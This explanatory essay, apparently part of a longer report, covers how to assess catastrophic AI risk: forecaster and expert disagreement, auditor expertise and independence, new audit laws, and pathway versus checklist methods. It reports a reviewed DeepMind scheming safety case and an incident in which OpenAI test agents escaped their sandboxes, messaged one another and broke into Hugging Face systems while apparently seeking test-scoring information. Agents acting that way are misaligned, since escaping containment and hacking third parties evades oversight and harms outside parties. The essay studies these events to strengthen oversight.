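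Even the process check requires some knowledge of the field. Brundage and colleagues think auditors of frontier companies need deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, with further specialists for subjects such as biological weapons. An accountant could establish that Larch's developer ran a virology test and that an executive approved the result, but not whether the test covered any of the obstacles that stop real attackers.

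Specialists miss things too. A virologist will know how people have produced viruses in the past, but may not think of a thief copying Larch or a customer opening ten accounts. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe wanted people who know a domain deeply and understand how AI changes the work in it. Such people are rare, though Jackson and colleagues expect the understanding of AI to spread.

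Having both generalists and specialists probably helps most when assessors challenge a developer's argument. Suppose the developer writes that Larch failed a test of virus production and so can't help with that step. A generalist who knows about testing would ask whether Larch had merely refused, and a virologist might ask whether production is what holds novices back. The developer could have a good answer to only one of these questions.

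Some workshop participants thought developers should build the basic risk models and outsiders should then validate, challenge or extend them with independent information. This would save specialists' time. But an outsider who starts from the developer's list of pathways may not notice that one is missing, so it seems wise to have the outsider write down some pathways before reading the list.

### When experts and forecasters disagree about catastrophe

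In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran a tournament that compared specialists with good generalist forecasters. The specialists were 80 experts in fields such as AI and biosecurity, and the generalists were 89 superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Both groups estimated the chance of various disasters by 2100. The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

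| Event by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median expert in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe caused by an engineered pathogen | 0.8% | 3% |

If the risk were the same every year, the experts' estimate for an AI catastrophe would be about 0.16% a year and the superforecasters' about 0.03%. A government that tolerated 0.1% a year from all AI systems together would find the risk too high on the experts' estimate but acceptable on the superforecasters'.

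The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates hardly converged. Each had reason to distrust the other's estimate. People who already fear AI may be more likely to make a career of studying its dangers, which would raise the experts' median. Superforecasters earned their reputations on questions that resolved within a year or two, often with many precedents, and that record may not carry over to an unprecedented event at the end of the century.

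The Institute later checked the tournament's short-term questions that had resolved by 2025. Neither group was clearly more accurate overall. Individual forecasters' accuracy on those questions also had little connection to their beliefs about long-term risk, so a regulator couldn't settle the dispute by trusting whoever had the better short-term record.

### Underestimating AI progress

Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that by 2025 an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The experts gave 8.6%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced in July 2025 that their systems had reached that standard. The experts did better on this question, but a planner who relied on them would still have been surprised.

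The Institute runs a standing panel that regularly surveys AI experts and others. In 2026 it concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert appears to be substantially underestimating AI progress. This is a good reason to distrust any risk estimate that depends on a guess about what next year's models will be able to do. It doesn't show that the median expert is underestimating the danger, because a model with high scores may still give little practical help, as in the trial with 153 novices.

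The Institute's work on biology offers a way to limit the problem. In 2025 it asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, or at 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most experts expected models to reach that level only after 2030. The Institute and SecureBio then tested current models and found that one released in April 2025 had already reached it.

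Suppose one of those experts had thought there was a 5% chance that models would be that good in 2025. Her overall estimate for the year would have been:

0.05 × 1.5% + 0.95 × 0.3% = 0.36%

After learning the test result, she would have to quadruple her estimate to 1.5%, even though she had learned nothing new about viruses. Her mistake was about AI, and an assessor could have avoided it by asking her only for the two conditional figures and using a test to find out which applied.

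Her conditional estimate might also change. If models pass the test and no epidemic follows, she may decide that the test means less than she had assumed. That would be reasonable if she had new evidence about what stops attackers, such as the novice trial, but not if her only reason were a year without an epidemic.

### Can a generalist estimate a technical step?

According to Jackson and colleagues, human domain experts give the most valid estimates. This claim rests on judgement rather than measurement, and workshop participants also heard that some superforecasters could compete with specialists on certain estimation tasks. The participants left open whether superforecasters can usefully estimate, for example, how likely it is that a model's ability meaningfully helps an attacker with a particular step of a cyberattack.

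A superforecaster typically starts from how often similar things have happened and adjusts for what is different this time. This works for predicting the number of ransomware groups active next year, because there are records of earlier years. It works much less well for predicting whether Larch would enable such a group to take data out of a hospital without setting off an alarm. There are hardly any similar cases to count, and a forecaster who doesn't know how the alarms work can't tell which cases are similar.

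A specialist who knows how the alarms work may still be bad at turning that knowledge into a probability. She may remember the one spectacular break-in she investigated and forget the many attempts that failed. Jackson and colleagues note that experts struggle to give informed estimates without data to start from. They want an experienced facilitator to run estimation exercises, which is a job for a generalist.

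Uplift trials could help answer the workshop's question. Before a trial began, virologists and superforecasters could each predict how many participants would complete each step with and without the model. If the virologists predicted that 45% would succeed at a step, the superforecasters predicted 15%, and 20% did, the virologists would have missed by 25 points and the superforecasters by 5. One step would prove little, but a few dozen steps from several trials would show whether one group is consistently closer.

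It would be worth adding a third group, made up of superforecasters who had spent an hour questioning a virologist. If they did as well as the best of the others, an assessment would need only a few specialists to explain the obstacles and a larger number of generalists to supply the probabilities. If they did no better than the superforecasters who had not consulted a virologist, the specialists would have to make the estimates.

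### Three psychiatrists, 360 answers

Specialists may still disagree with one another. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 answers that language models had given to invented messages about mental health. After practising with the scoring guide for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists worked separately, without knowing which model had written which answer. They scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy, correctness and likelihood of harm.

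This study is useful here because the psychiatrists were highly trained, had a shared rubric and still disagreed a great deal. It did not examine catastrophic risk, however, since they judged single replies to one person, and nobody traced a chain of events or estimated the chance of a mass killing.

Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, or ICC. Unlike the simple form of Cohen's kappa, it treats a 4 and a 5 as closer together than a 1 and a 5. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers:

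ICC = variation between answers / (variation between answers + variation between raters + remaining error)

If the psychiatrists had always agreed on each answer's score, the ICC would have been 1. Across all eight factors it was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variation in scores reflected the answers. On individual factors, it ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor.

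A larger panel would appear to solve the problem. The reliability of an average of k raters is:

k × 0.269 / (1 + (k − 1) × 0.269)

For three psychiatrists this gives 0.525, which is fair, and for nine it gives 0.77, which counts as excellent. But an excellent score only means that another panel of nine from the same profession would probably produce similar averages. The nine could still disagree with each other, and their average could still be wrong.

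Much of the disagreement was systematic. One psychiatrist, Rater A, scored higher than Rater C in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%. The widest gap was on "boundaries", meaning how clearly an answer acknowledged the model's limits. Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, including 163 of the 170 that Rater A gave a 4.

Interviews showed why the raters disagreed. Rater C gave a high score only if the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Both standards are clear, and both psychiatrists seem to have applied them consistently. Averaging a 4 and a 2 gives a 3, which neither of them thought was right, and on a larger panel the average would depend on how many members shared Rater C's standard.

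Jafari and colleagues conclude that better measurement can't resolve such differences, because they come from different clinical philosophies. That may be too pessimistic about the scores, since a rubric could replace "boundaries" with two questions: whether the answer states that it comes from an AI, and whether it suggests professional help. The psychiatrists would probably agree on both. They would still disagree about whether an answer that doesn't say it comes from an AI is unsafe, but a reader could see exactly what the dispute was about.

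Jafari and colleagues also report that the psychiatrists disagreed most about the most safety-critical answers, which is nearly right. Scores for answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts differed from their average by 0.598 points, compared with 0.602 for answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations and 0.461 for answers about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The difference of 0.14 points between suicide and ADHD is small on a five-point scale.

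The low ICC is limited evidence about specialists. The statistic falls when the answers being rated are similar in quality, so the same three people might have produced a higher figure if more of the answers had been obviously bad. The study also had no generalists for comparison. Generalists might have disagreed even more, or agreed closely because they all overlooked the same things.

Specialists assessing catastrophic risk could differ in much the same way. Suppose Larch gives a novice information that is already public but would have taken him a month to find. One virologist may call this harmless because none of it is secret, while another may call it dangerous because it saved him a month. An assessment should publish the standard each specialist used, because averaging their ratings would hide these differences.

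### Who is available?

Perhaps a few hundred people worked in specialised AI safety evaluation at the start of 2026, and only some of them knew much about biology or weapons. Many AI experts own shares in frontier AI companies, and Brundage and colleagues point out that excluding all shareholders could leave too few qualified auditors. They would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit and require the rest of the team to disclose theirs.

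General audit and consulting firms have also begun to offer AI assurance. They have far more staff, long experience of handling confidential records and procedures for checking each other's work. But they usually lack people who can tell a good test of a frontier model from a bad one. Brundage and colleagues suggest that these firms team up with specialised AI assessment organisations, under a lead auditor who takes responsibility for the whole audit. They also suggest training academics, who often have the technical skills already and could benefit from the extra income.

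A mixed team can lose information when one member summarises another's findings. Suppose a virologist reports that Larch gives no useful help with production as long as it can't see photographs of the user's experiment. A lead auditor who doesn't understand why photographs matter might shorten this to "no useful help with production". A month later, the developer lets customers upload images, and nobody realises that the finding no longer holds. To guard against this, each specialist could approve the final wording of any conclusion that relies on their work.

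Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors, with a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and endorsements for specialities such as biosecurity. Accreditation would help buyers who can't judge expertise directly, but it wouldn't show that two endorsed specialists would reach the same verdict. To check this, Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, and having a second auditor repeat some audits with the same access.

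### Assessors inside the company

Even an assessor who knows AI or biology well needs some knowledge that exists only inside the company. A monitoring system may look sound in its documentation while staff ignore half of its warnings. Outside evaluators have mostly tested models through an external interface, which doesn't show how staff respond to warnings.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that independent evaluators have access to internal systems, staff and documents much like an employee's, and that they usually work in the company's offices. Regulators already do something similar in nuclear power, banking and meat production. Working on site makes it easier to show evaluators sensitive systems without letting the data leave the building.

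Two such assessments of frontier developers had taken place by September 2026. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The investigators couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

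The Anthropic pilot shows that one skilled person with good access can find faults the company had missed. That person examined only part of one system, so we can't infer from the pilot how many faults remained. At OpenAI, being on site wasn't enough without wider access and more people.

Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive details before publication, but the evaluator would keep editorial control, so the developer couldn't delete a finding just because it was unflattering. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting embedded evaluators.

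The proposal concentrates on how companies monitor their internal AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned, meaning they behave as intended. Assessing these requires specialists in AI and computer security. A team chosen for that work could spend a year at Larch's developer without learning whether Larch helps novices to grow viruses. Charnock and colleagues expect to need wider expertise, and sometimes several organisations, as assessments cover more subjects.

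An evaluator who spends years working closely with the monitoring team will understand its work better but may find it harder to report that the work is poor. The US nuclear regulator keeps resident inspectors at power plants and normally moves them on after at most seven years. Charnock and colleagues recommend vetting evaluators and having them wait before taking certain new jobs, mainly to protect companies' secrets. A waiting period before an evaluator could join the assessed company would also protect her independence.

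### Who pays the auditor?

An expert auditor is of little use if she has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public oversight, partly because governments struggle to hire and keep enough technical staff, and partly to avoid giving one institution all the power over AI. But they acknowledge that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries. At the energy company Enron and the payments company Wirecard, auditors failed to stop huge frauds.

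An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much it can matter who chooses, pays and checks the assessors. Industrial plants there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan reported in 2013 on a trial in which some plants, picked at random, instead got randomly assigned auditors, paid from a central fund. Other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. The auditors hadn't become more expert. Because several things changed at once, we can't tell from the trial how much of the effect came from the payment and how much from the rechecks.

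Nobody can check an estimate that Larch raises the risk of an outbreak by a factor of 2.5 the way a second inspector can check a pollution reading, by measuring again. A lenient assessor could choose slightly lower figures at each step and defend every one of them. Conflicts of interest may therefore do more damage in pathway analysis than in process checks, and pathway analysis is also where independent specialists are scarcest.

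Financial regulators try to keep auditors from depending on one client, often with a benchmark of 10% or 15% of the auditor's yearly fees. An auditor with equally large clients needs at least seven to keep each below 15%. The Future of Life Institute's latest index covers only nine companies, so one auditor would have to work for most of the industry, and a second could hardly do the same. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could take on other kinds of client. Paying auditors from a central fund and having an independent body assign them would avoid the problem more directly. Brundage and colleagues want progress on alternatives to direct payment by the end of 2026.

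They also want an oversight body with the power to withdraw an auditor's credentials, modelled on the one the United States created for financial auditors after Enron. Under licensing, an auditor who is caught cutting corners can be punished, but she still has the same reason to cut them. They note that conflicts of interest have persisted in financial auditing despite the reforms. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop warned that an organisation shouldn't sell services to a developer and later audit it. Because the field has so few specialists, that rule will sometimes exclude the person who knows the subject best.

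The opposite worry is that auditors will avoid the most dangerous systems. An auditor's fee is tiny compared with the damages in a lawsuit over a catastrophe, or over a critical report that drives down a company's share price. Brundage and colleagues therefore want legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow recognised practices, while ensuring that victims still have someone to sue. Their case for an audit industry deserves some caution because several of them work for organisations that could be hired as auditors.

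### What the law asks of an assessor

California became the first US state to regulate who may audit AI when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on September 9, 2026. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state from January 2029 if they check whether an AI system's controls comply with state law. They may not audit their own earlier work, or accept an audit if a financial or other interest would probably impair their objectivity. They also may not assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the same company within the past 12 months. According to CalMatters, the public will be able to report misconduct through the state's registry.

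To register, an auditor has to list its certifications, describe its services and provide an operating procedure that refers to recognised standards. Mondaq's list of registration requirements does not include knowledge of biology or network security, or experience of tracing pathways. A general audit firm could probably meet these requirements more easily than a group of virologists.

The other law, SB 813, creates a voluntary higher tier of independent verification organisations, which the state designates. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of the bill defined them as auditors with "demonstrated expertise". If the state assesses expertise in auditing AI as a whole, readers won't be able to tell from a designation whether anyone on the team could judge a step in a biological attack.

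Neither law requires a developer to get an audit. Mondaq says an audit can help a developer reduce its legal liability. This gives developers a reason to pay for audits, but also a reason to look for easy ones.

Illinois goes further. SB 315, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to independently audit whether they comply with the section on safety frameworks. The framework must also explain how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. But a compliance audit mainly checks process. If Larch's developer had promised in its framework to trace pathways, the auditor would have reason to look for them, but if it had promised only to run a multiple-choice test, the auditor might confirm that it had done so and go no further.

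The EU's code of practice comes closest to requiring domain expertise. Its signatories have to arrange for "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" to test their models, and under the code, evaluation teams should combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. The exceptions include one for a developer that has searched for qualified evaluators and found none, so a shortage of specialists can weaken the requirement. The code makes the developer responsible for modelling risks from scenarios, and none of these rules appears to require outside assessors to do their own pathway analysis.

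California may soon ask for more. On September 18, Newsom ordered the state to bring forward some of the deadlines in both laws by about a year. He also raised the possibility of placing verification organisations inside frontier companies, and convened an expert group whose advice on strengthening the state's AI safety laws is due in November 2026. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report published that month, Scott Singer and colleagues say that California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. The list of contributors shows how small the field is. One member of the writing group has since moved to Anthropic, and one adviser to OpenAI.

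The state could require each audit report to name the pathways the team examined, who judged the technical steps, and what experience they had. Readers could then tell whether a finding of "no significant biological risk" came from someone who had worked with viruses or someone who had only read the developer's summary. Such a rule would be useful even if it didn't require every auditor to employ a virologist.

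## What does each approach miss, and can one assessment use both?

A reader who knows which pathways an assessment team examined can look for the ones it left out. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) drew up their own pathways to severe harm and compared them with those in a document Google DeepMind had published about one of its models.

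### What DeepMind's researchers claimed

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the practice to the British nuclear industry, which formally introduced it in 1965. Carmakers and hospitals have since adopted it. The writer of a safety case starts with one main claim, divides it into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. Reviewers then look for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a step in the argument.

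Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published their safety case in 2025. It concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer didn't intend, and it covers Gemini 2.5 Pro as used inside the company. They argued in two steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans. It would also need at least basic situational awareness, meaning some knowledge of what it is and where it is running.
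2. Tests on stand-in tasks indicate that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

This argument depends heavily on the assumption that severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that its model lacks stealth and, independently, 90% sure that it lacks situational awareness. The chance that the model lacks at least one of them is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1, or 99%. But if either ability alone could be enough for severe harm, the developer has to show that the model lacks both, and the chance of that is only 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. The remaining doubt rises from 1% to 19% with the same test results.

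Barrett and colleagues think either ability could be enough in some circumstances. For example, a model with little situational awareness might find what it needs to know in the documents that staff give it. They recommend that DeepMind argue that a model lacks both.

### A list and a set of pathways in one review

The six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months. They began by comparing the safety case with what engineers in other industries expect such a document to specify, in effect a checklist. This exposed several gaps. Phuong and colleagues hadn't defined severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in one incident. Phuong and colleagues also hadn't specified whether "internal deployment" meant Google DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. They hadn't described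 the tools, memory and monitoring around the model either.

The reviewers then developed their own pathways, which fall into four groups.

| What happens | Does the model need stealth and situational awareness? | Reviewers' view of plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| A misaligned model weakens safeguards, and a later model causes harm they would have prevented | Awareness probably, stealth generally not | Low to moderate, but rising |
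| Staff rely on AI so much that they stop understanding and checking their own safeguards | Neither | High without strong oversight |
| A misaligned model causes severe harm directly | Some of each, but less than DeepMind assumed | From low to medium-high, depending on the harm |
| An employee gives a model too much access by mistake, and it causes harm that the employee never intended | Neither, though either would help | Moderate without extra safeguards |

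DeepMind's researchers considered three threats: sabotage of code, of research and of decisions. A company could rule out all three and still suffer harm because its staff became careless or made a mistake. Evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't scheme does almost nothing to rule out those risks.

The pathways in which safeguards weaken over time also make it harder to assess models one at a time. A model might never cause harm itself but leave the company less able to contain its successor. An assessor who considered only what the first model could do would approve it.

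Harm from ordinary unreliability has precedents outside AI. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost billions of dollars. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes, and lost over $460 million. In both cases, someone made a bad change to a system with wide reach and the usual checks failed, though nobody was hiding anything. Barrett and colleagues use both cases against DeepMind's premise that humans under normal oversight can't cause severe harm. CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight's losses fall short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold.

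DeepMind's researchers could reply that their paper is mostly about scheming, so accidents were never part of it. That seems a fair defence of the text, but their top-level claim was that the model could not cause severe harm "even if it was misaligned", and it didn't mention scheming. An executive who read only that claim might think the case covered much more than it did.

The review has limits too. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had meant it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for deployment. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the authors' natural bias in the other direction. Their plausibility ratings are their own judgements and don't include probabilities. DeepMind's researchers had also raised many of the objections, for example that an AI might act too fast for human overseers.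 The review gives good reason to doubt that DeepMind's argument established safety, but it doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

The reviewers used both methods, finding missing definitions by checking the document against a list and missing harms by tracing pathways. Some of the most useful doubts came instead from each reviewer reading the paper alone at the start. One was that a model doesn't need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively, but the team had no time to develop this.

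### A breach that began as a test

Less than three months after the review appeared, AI agents at OpenAI did serious damage where monitoring was weak. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what happened in July, when the company was testing how well several models could hack. Without being told to, the agents got out of their isolated environments, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

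According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test would be scored. Many had impossible tasks. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among 198 that none of its models had ever solved.

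The agents obtained some private data, and OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. This was far from a catastrophe by any definition in use, but the harm arose from an assessment. Testers had run a capable model with weaker safeguards than customers' versions have, to learn whether it was dangerous.

Barrett and colleagues came fairly close to anticipating this incident in April. One of their examples of employee error was a badly configured test environment that lets an agent reach real systems. They also noted, as a subject for further study, that many copies of a model might together have far more access than any single copy. But they were writing about Google, and the cause they imagined was a researcher granting too much access. OpenAI had tested and validated its environment, and the agents got out through flaws that nobody had known about.

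METR had also assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It concluded, as summarised in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), that such agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they run without human knowledge. This warning is more general, because the summary doesn't single out agents under test.

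Among checklists, SaferAI's rubric has criteria for containment, which Stelling and colleagues define as security that prevents a model from being stolen or copying itself elsewhere. Those risks are related to the breach but different from it. Stelling and colleagues also point out that California's SB 53 requires frameworks to cover internal deployments, though it isn't clear that a test counts as an internal deployment. OpenAI's post mentions no earlier analysis of such a pathway, but there may have been one. These documents therefore show only that at least one published pathway analysis had named testing as a possible source of severe harm before the breach.

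The breach also shows how a company could earn a tick on a checklist that is only weak evidence of safety. An assessor who asked in June whether OpenAI had validated its test environment could truthfully have written "yes". The assessor could have written "mostly" for whether OpenAI monitored its models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, because the company monitored many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents. But it didn't run those monitors on these tests. Someone who traced the causal pathway from a hacking test would have had to ask what would stop an agent if the environment failed, and would probably have noticed that there was very little to stop it.

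OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too generous, because the company improved its monitoring with hindsight during its investigation, and the monitors it had in July might have done worse.

One team at OpenAI had seen part of the problem in late May, when it noticed that an agent was leaving messages for others and had reached the internet. But the leaders who dealt with a related security problem on July 5 didn't know how significant this was. They fixed what they had found, and testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. A pathway analysis is of little use if the people who could add a step to it don't talk to the people who maintain it.

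### Risks that drop off the list

Whoever draws pathways first has to decide which harms to start from, and a whole class of risk can disappear at that point. Maynard (2026), in *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, calls the ones that companies leave out "orphan risks". His main example is persuasion at OpenAI:

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | Listed persuasion as one of four tracked risks, with its own scale from low to critical |
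| April 2025 | Removed it, because it didn't fit a framework for preventing thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| May 2026 | Covered "harmful manipulation" in a new document written to meet Californian and European law |

In between, OpenAI handled persuasion through its usage policies and investigations of misuse. Maynard objects that the company no longer published thresholds or committed in advance to any response, so outsiders couldn't follow how its thinking changed. He doesn't claim that it ignored the risk. He sees little evidence that the danger suddenly grew before May 2026, but regulators had started to influence the list.

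Maynard compared documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta and identified four filters that determine which risks companies keep: whether they can measure the risk, how severe it is, whether anyone can audit it and how much it would hurt them competitively. The filters other than severity have little to do with how bad a risk is. His paper is a preprint that he rewrote from a draft by Anthropic's Claude, so the filters warrant some caution. But anyone can check the dates against OpenAI's publications.

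OpenAI may have been right that persuasion can't kill thousands of people. But to know that, someone has to trace how a persuasive model might lead to deaths, for example by inciting violence, and find a step that fails. A broad list helps because assessors then have to write down a reason for leaving a risk out. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining what they had excluded. Cohere did explain that it left out self-replicating models, among other risks, because research on them was still immature. But Collman and colleagues' objection to Anthropic, that ignorance doesn't justify leaving a risk out, applies here too.

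A checklist can't include a risk that nobody has thought of. It can only prompt an assessor to check whether the company is looking for such risks. All twelve frameworks scored between 0% and 10% on this check. Amazon and G42 suggested that attempts to make a model misbehave might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA said it might test for "emerging risks", but none described a process meant to find new categories of risk. Meta has since said that it holds workshops for this purpose. Companies can miss familiar risks too. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most organisations don't systematically list even the ways people might misuse their systems.

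### Assessing Larch 2 with both

Suppose Larch's developer has built a successor, Larch 2, which can work alone for days. The company accepts a 0.1% chance per year of severe harm from the model.

The assessors start with a grid. The rows are six kinds of harm: biological attack, chemical attack, cyberattack, loss of control, manipulation, and ordinary error in an important system. The columns are testing, use inside the company, and public release. For each of the 18 boxes, the assessors check whether the developer has good evidence that the risk is low. Two colleagues who haven't seen the grid spend a day looking for harms that don't fit in it.

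The developer has good evidence for 16 of the 18 boxes, or 89%. A checklist with a pass mark of 80% would approve Larch 2, because averaging lets the full boxes make up for the empty ones.

The developer has also traced two pathways itself. It estimates the yearly risk at 0.02% for a biological attack after release and 0.03% for a cyberattack by a customer. The total of 0.05% is half the risk the company accepts, so Larch 2 would pass this analysis too. But like any such total, it covers only the pathways that somebody chose to model.

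The combined assessment requires a pathway for every box that could plausibly lead to severe harm. The assessors identify four such boxes. The developer has traced pathways for two of them, and the other two, cyberattack during testing and manipulation after release, are the empty boxes.

The developer runs ten large rounds of hacking tests a year. Experts estimate a 2% chance per round that agents get out of the test environment. Nobody monitors these tests, so nothing else would stop the agents, and the experts see a 1% chance that they would then do severe damage:

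10 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.002, or 0.2% a year

This pathway alone carries twice the risk the company accepts, so the assessors block Larch 2 regardless of its average. The developer then extends its monitoring to the tests. If the monitors stop 90% of escaped agents in time, the risk from this pathway falls to 0.02%, and the assessors approve the model.

| | Checklist alone | Developer's own pathways | Combined assessment |
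|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 16 of 18, pass | 0.05% a year, pass | 0.25% a year, blocked |
| After the fix | 17 of 18, pass | 0.05% a year, pass | 0.07% a year, approved |

The fix raised the checklist score by one point and cut the risk by more than two thirds. Nobody would have traced the testing pathway without the grid, and tracing it showed that the empty box mattered more than the one mark the developer lost for it.

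The result depends on the 90%, so the assessors should check that figure. The developer could stage 30 harmless escapes and see how many the monitors catch in time. Monitors that missed 10% of escapes would catch all 30 only about 4% of the time (0.9^30), so a perfect result would be fairly strong evidence that they miss less than 10%. A real escape might still look different from a staged one.

Manipulation, by contrast, doesn't block approval under this definition of severe harm. The assessors conclude that Larch 2 could help to distort an election, but they find no plausible route to mass death or a billion-dollar loss. They publish their reasoning and name the team that will keep monitoring the risk, so that someone remains responsible for it.

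The approval has to cover testing as well as release. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so an assessor who examined models only before launch would have missed it.

### When does a pathway block approval?

The rule for Larch 2 was simple because one estimate clearly exceeded the limit. In general, a severe pathway should count as unresolved if the top of its estimated range exceeds the tolerance, or if nobody can explain what would stop it. Barrett and colleagues support a rule of this kind. They think a developer can't accept the remaining risk until it has answered the known objections to its safety case.

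Taken literally, the rule could block every model, because nobody can completely rule out every route to disaster. Barrett and colleagues allow doubts to remain if someone has assessed the risk they pose, told the people who need to know and formally accepted it. A company could apply this by having a named executive formally accept each remaining risk and publish the estimate of it. That would weaken the rule, because an executive under pressure could accept almost any risk. But outsiders would know who accepted each risk and how large it was estimated to be, which is more than they would learn from an average score.

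The assessors should also publish enough for others to check their work:

- the definition of severe harm, and a description of the system they assessed, including its tools and who uses it
- the whole grid, with a reason for each box they left without a pathway
- each pathway's estimated range, and what closed it
- what would end the approval, such as a new tool or a jump in test scores
- a log of incidents in which agents went beyond their instructions
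- what they withheld, and how their conclusion depends on it

METR wants companies to keep a systematic log of such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. If OpenAI had recorded its May observation in a log that its security leaders read, they might have understood in July what they were dealing with.

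### Would it cost too much?

The review of DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months for one round of comments on one argument about one kind of risk. At that rate, reviewing the four pathways for Larch 2 would take 16 person-months, and the field has few qualified people.

But a good part of that work looks avoidable. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and spent time reconstructing what it hadn't published, including a model of the whole system. They write that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents. They also tried weighing the evidence with a formal theory of confirmation, and found the exercise valuable but its outputs "not directly useful". A developer's second assessment should also take less work than its first, since many pathways will carry over to the next model.

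Investigating a failure is expensive too. METR estimates that its short investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, not counting what OpenAI and Hugging Face spent.

### Would it be too slow?

The pace of model releases is harder to deal with. DeepMind's researchers expected their safety case to hold for immediate successors for up to four months. A three-month outside review that began on the day of publication would leave at most one month in which its conclusions still applied. A company that releases models every few weeks could be two versions ahead by the time the reviewers finished.

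Feakins and colleagues would say that such a review starts too late. In aviation, engineers build up the safety case while they design the aircraft, which leaves less to establish at the end. They criticise AI safety cases for concentrating on deployment and covering little of development. If assessors followed a model from the start of training, they could trace most pathways before the final version existed and then check only what had changed. This should work for pathways that depend on the company's systems and staff, but it will work less well for abilities that appear late in training. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether a much faster review is possible.

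If assessors can't keep up, a company can also slow down. After the breach, OpenAI paused some of its training and kept its largest planned run on hold while it improved its safeguards. It described the cost and delay as significant, and blocking a test round in early July would probably have caused much less of both.

### Would it turn into paperwork?

Engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that merely confirms what its authors had already decided. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has argued that safety cases harm people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Adding a grid and a publication list would give a company even more documents to fill in.

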